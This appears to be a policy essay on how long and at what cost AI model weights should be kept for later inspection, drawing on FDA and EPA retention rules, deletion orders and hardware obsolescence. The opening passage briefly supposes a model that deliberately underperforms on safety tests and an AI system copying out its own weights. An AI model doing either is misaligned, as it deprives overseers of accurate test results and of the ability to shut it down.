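The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* against promises like Anthropic's to preserve every released model. He imagines that a future Claude model turns out, months after release, to have extremely dangerous abilities to design biological weapons, hack or improve itself. Safety tests might have missed this, partly because a capable model can deliberately underperform. Anthropic would then need to shut the model down quickly, and keeping the weights could be reckless, since an outsider might steal them or an AI system might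 copy them out. Häggström concludes that if such a case is plausible, Anthropic should not have made the promise.

A reader replied that researchers could keep the model offline in a maximum-security facility, study why it behaved dangerously, and delete it on a fixed date. Governments have made a similar choice with smallpox, which one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still hold for research. Model weights are harder to account for than vials of virus because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

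Häggström accepts that offline storage may sometimes make sense, but does not want an earlier promise to distort the decision. This is a good argument against an unconditional rule, but a weaker one against keeping a model for a short investigation. If a model proves far more dangerous than its safety report suggested, its tests are among those that most need checking. The law could let a regulator order early destruction after inspectors have had a chance to examine the model. The developer should not make that decision alone, because it might be destroying evidence against itself. Destroying the reserve copy would also achieve little if the developer kept other copies.

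### Orders to delete a model

A court or regulator may require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models developed with users' photos. An FTC settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, also required the company to direct third parties to delete algorithms developed from images that its facial-recognition system had collected. Such an order might still cover a reserve copy held by an outside custodian.

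Whether the two duties conflict depends on the purpose of the order. If the FTC wants to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have used, a sealed copy that the company cannot open does little harm. If the model can reproduce private photographs or medical records, keeping even an offline copy leaves the people in them at risk.

The safest default is to follow the deletion order, but the judge or agency should first ask whether anyone needs the model as evidence, because a developer with an embarrassing safety result might welcome an order to destroy it. If keeping the model carries little risk, the order could allow the custodian to hold a sealed copy until a particular investigation ends. If the risk is high, the custodian could delete the weights and keep the manifest, hashes and test logs, with any private data removed. Investigators could still read what the model did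 in the original test, but nobody could run it again.

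## How long should the copy be kept, and what would it cost?

A sensible default is to keep each copy for as long as the developer offers the model and for five years afterwards, with a fixed end date for models whose weights are public. At late-2026 prices, a commercial archive would charge about $7,200 to store three copies of 20 checkpoints, each with a trillion parameters, for five years. Rerunning one of those checkpoints in a large test of an agent could cost more than $100,000, and the equipment needed to run it may become unavailable long before the files do.

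### Why FDA chose five years

The five-year minimum for drug samples runs from FDA's approval of the application or, if FDA does not approve it, from the end of the study. The samples can still matter without approval because a company may withdraw an unsuccessful application and resubmit it with the same data.

FDA rejected any retention period that ended at approval because it wanted time to collect the samples. In 1993, it prioritized pre-approval inspections for new chemical entities, drugs with a narrow margin between a useful and a harmful dose, and generic versions of the 200 most prescribed drugs. It also inspected when a factory was new or the applicant had never applied before. Other drugs could reach the market before anyone had collected a sample.

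One commenter wanted the five-year retention period to start when the study ended, because laboratories often don't learn when a customer's drug is approved. FDA told laboratories to require notice of approval in their contracts. Commenters estimated that starting the period at approval would mean storing samples of a generic drug for six to eight years in total, and samples of a new drug for seven to twelve.

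The Bolar case supports the later start, because FDA did not find Pharmakinetics' 1982 letter until 1989. A five-year period that began with the study would almost certainly have ended by then.

Companies that worried about decay also objected to the cost of refrigerating or dehumidifying old samples. FDA replied that storage under the conditions on the label was enough, since the agency could still identify an expired tablet. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is more lenient about laboratory studies of chemicals. Its rules, in eCFR's *Reporting of study results*, require laboratories to keep fragile samples only while they are good enough to evaluate, and for at most five or ten years, depending on the type of test. EPA can also end this requirement early, normally after an audit finds that the study followed the rules.

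FDA estimated that its rule would cost about $100,000 a year for 360 applications, or roughly $280 each. Buying the reference products accounted for $94,000 of this, based on the retail prices of 16 widely prescribed medicines. Storage, at half a square foot per sample for five years, accounted for $2,800. Cutting the period to three years would therefore have saved about $1,100 a year.

### Old files and old machines

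Model weights do not decay as tablets do, so a custodian needs only enough copies to guard against a disk failure, a fire or a clerical mistake.

Running the weights is harder, because a serving program depends on particular versions of other software and on a driver, the program through which a computer controls its chips. Manufacturers eventually stop supporting old chips. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017 and dropped support for it in CUDA 13, the 2025 version of its programming tools. Older versions still work on surviving V100s, but an inspector would have to find enough of those chips. Judging by the V100, a five-year-old copy would probably still run on chips available to rent, but a ten-year-old copy might not.

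A container solves part of the problem by packaging a program with its libraries and settings so that it runs the same way on another computer. For Heron 3, the invented model in the earlier manifest, a container could hold the tokenizer, the compiler and build 2.8 of the serving software. It would not preserve the chips, driver or core operating system, which the host computer must supply. The custodian should also test the container with the network disconnected, because a program that downloads a library or checks a licence online will fail once the server it contacts is gone.

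Emulation, in which software imitates old hardware, works well for ordinary computers and could keep the simulated company network in Heron 3's hacking tasks usable for decades. It is much less practical for AI chips, because detailed simulators run many thousands of times slower than the chips themselves. At 10,000 times slower, a two-hour test would take more than two years.

The realistic way to keep a model usable for longer than the chip it runs on is to move it to a newer one. If the developer has documented the architecture, engineers can rewrite the code for the new hardware. The new version may not reproduce every answer word for word, but it should give harmful answers at nearly the same rates. To check the new version, the custodian needs a working copy of the old system, so that it can run the original logs through both and compare the probabilities they give to each token.

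Periodic test runs show the custodian when to make the move. Once a year, the custodian could start each stored system, give it 100 fixed prompts and compare the results with the first year's. Without these runs, the custodian might not discover that a system no longer starts until an inspector needs it. The hash would still identify the copy, but the inspector couldn't repeat the test without expensive repairs.

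### Four rules for the period

Suppose a developer tests a model in January 2027 and releases it in February. The table compares four possible rules, with a five-year term for any rule that needs one.

| Rule | Developer replaces the model in June 2027 | Weights are public | Developer fails in February 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term from testing | Until January 2032 | Until January 2032 | Until January 2032, if someone pays |
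| Deployment plus a term | Until June 2032 | No clear end, because others can keep offering the model | Until February 2034, if someone pays |
| Time limit for legal claims | Depends on the claim and when the harm occurs | The same, but new harm may occur for many years | Depends on whether anyone is left to sue |
| Company's lifetime | Indefinitely | Indefinitely | Until February 2029 |

The simplest rule is to keep the copy for a fixed term that starts at testing, because the custodian knows the end date when the copy arrives. This works well for a model that the developer replaces within months. But if the model stayed in service for six years, the custodian could delete the copy while customers were still using the model.

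Keeping the copy for as long as the model is deployed, plus a fixed term, avoids that problem. New York's 2025 bill and the Illinois law both set this period for certain documents. For o3, which OpenAI plans to shut down on December 11, 2026, a five-year term would end in December 2031. As with drug laboratories, the custodian would need the developer to report the shutdown. If the developer never released the model, the term could run from the test, much as FDA counts from the study when it does not approve a drug.

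The rule doesn't work well for public weights. Other companies could offer Llama 4 Maverick long after Meta had lost interest in it, so its deployment might never end. The period could instead run for a fixed time from the day the developer published the weights. If the published file had the same hash as the tested one, the custodian could also keep fewer copies of it, but would still need the rest of the tested configuration.

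A rule based on legal claims would require keeping the copy for as long as anyone could need it in court. In the United States, the general time limit for seeking federal civil penalties is five years. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It generally gives injured people three years from when they should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Claims normally end ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A custodian could not work out a single end date from these limits, and a 25-year-old copy would be very hard to run. A more practical rule would set a fixed term and let a court or regulator extend it for a particular model when a dispute begins.

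Anthropic has promised to preserve its released models for at least as long as the company exists. This is generous while the company prospers, but it offers no protection if the company fails. People winding up a failed developer may want to sell its models or stop paying for storage. When a laboratory closes, EPA requires its material to go to the sponsor's archives. In AI, the sponsor's counterpart is the developer whose results are in question, so it would be safer to follow FDA, which requires an independent third party.

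If a developer went out of business, an outside custodian would already have the copy but would need money to keep it. The developer could pay for storage in advance. At the archive prices below, storing three copies of one checkpoint for five years would cost $360.

### The storage bill

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Twenty such checkpoints a year would take up 40 terabytes, or 120 if each were kept in three copies. *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists AWS's cheapest cloud archive at about $1 per terabyte per month, with retrieval within 12 hours. At that price, one year's checkpoints would cost $120 a month, or $7,200 over five years. A developer that added 20 checkpoints every year and deleted each after five years would eventually store 600 terabytes and pay $7,200 a year.

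Test logs add little to the storage needed. The AI research evaluation described earlier used almost 13 million tokens, which would take up roughly 50 megabytes as plain text. Disk images of simulated networks are larger, but one set can serve many checkpoints.

*The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in September that demand from AI data centres had doubled the price of hard drives and solid-state drives. The storage company NetApp has raised its prices for hard-drive systems by up to 40 percent (Kovar, 2026, *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*). But even if the archive price doubled, the five-year bill would rise only to $14,400.

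Security could cost much more. A commercial archive is not an isolated vault, and two vault guards at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $300,000 a year, not including disks. Several developers could share that expense by using the same custodian.

### The cost of a retest

Retrieving a checkpoint from the archive is cheap. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, the customer pays for the retrieval and for a temporary copy at the standard storage rate, while still paying for the archived one. For 2 terabytes, the retrieval would cost about $40 and the temporary copy about $50 a month.

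The inspector would then need at least 12 Nvidia B200 chips to hold the weights alone, since each has about 180 gigabytes of usable memory. B200s usually come eight to a server, so the inspector would rent two servers, with 16 chips. The spare memory would hold the text the model was working on.

Rental prices for a B200 chip vary between indexes. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, gives early-December prices of $8.92 an hour from Ornn and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis. A week earlier, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the hourly price at $9.52. Ornn's and SemiAnalysis's prices were both higher than three months before, although The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. At Ornn's price, renting 16 chips costs about $143 an hour.

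The retests below use the 3,060 runs calculated earlier for detecting a doubled rate of harmful answers, and the 400 attempts in Heron 3's hacking test. They assume the system produces 1,000 tokens a second when answering short questions, or runs 32 agents at once.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storing one year's checkpoints for five years | 120 terabytes × $1 × 60 months | $7,200 |
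| Restoring one checkpoint for a month | Retrieval plus temporary copy | About $90 |
| 3,060 short answers of 2,000 tokens each | 1.7 hours × $143 | About $240 |
| 400 agent attempts of 10 hours each | 125 hours × $143 | About $17,800 |
| 3,060 agent attempts of 10 hours each | 956 hours × $143 | About $136,000 |

For tests with short answers, storage and computing are both cheap. For long agent tests, computing is the main cost. The largest retest costs about 19 times as much as storing the whole year's checkpoints for five years. At the other two rental prices, that retest would cost between $101,000 and $146,000. The number of agents that can run at once affects the cost more than the rental price does. If the system could handle only eight, the cost would rise to about $546,000.

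An inspector would rarely need the largest test. Running the original logs through the stored copy is much cheaper and might settle the dispute. The inspector could also repeat the 400 original attempts before deciding whether to pay for more. Engineers' time may then be the largest expense, because two engineers earning $150,000 a year would cost $25,000 if they spent a month getting an old system to start.

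### A runnable copy first, then cold storage

Keeping a copy runnable requires maintaining its software, but it doesn't require reserving chips. Leaving sixteen B200 chips idle for a year would cost about $1.25 million.

The developer and custodian could keep one copy of each checkpoint runnable until a year after release, then move it to the archive with the others. Many questions about a model come up within that time. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident in August 2026, about seven months after it happened, and the UK AI Security Institute published experiments on its July incident in October. The original chips are also easier to rent during the first year, and the engineers who built the system are more likely to still work at the company.

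Ordinary cloud storage costs roughly $25 per terabyte per month, so storing one runnable copy of each of the 20 checkpoints would cost about $12,000 for the year, compared with $480 in the archive. Each four-hour test run on 16 chips would add about $570. If the checkpoints shared four serving systems, the custodian could test one checkpoint on each system for about $2,300 a year. It should continue these runs, perhaps less often, after moving the weights to the archive, because otherwise the files could remain intact but become unusable.

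AWS charges for at least 180 days of storage in its cheapest archive, even if the customer deletes a file sooner. That minimum charge is only $36 for three copies of one checkpoint, so developers have little reason to wait until they know whether they will rely on a checkpoint's results before depositing it.

When the period ends, the custodian could delete the weights but keep the manifest, hashes and logs for much longer, because they take up little space and need no special chips. A regulator could also follow EPA in allowing earlier deletion once an inspector has checked the copy. This would suit models that are dangerous to store, but for most others it would save very little, and researchers could not test the old models with methods developed after the inspection.
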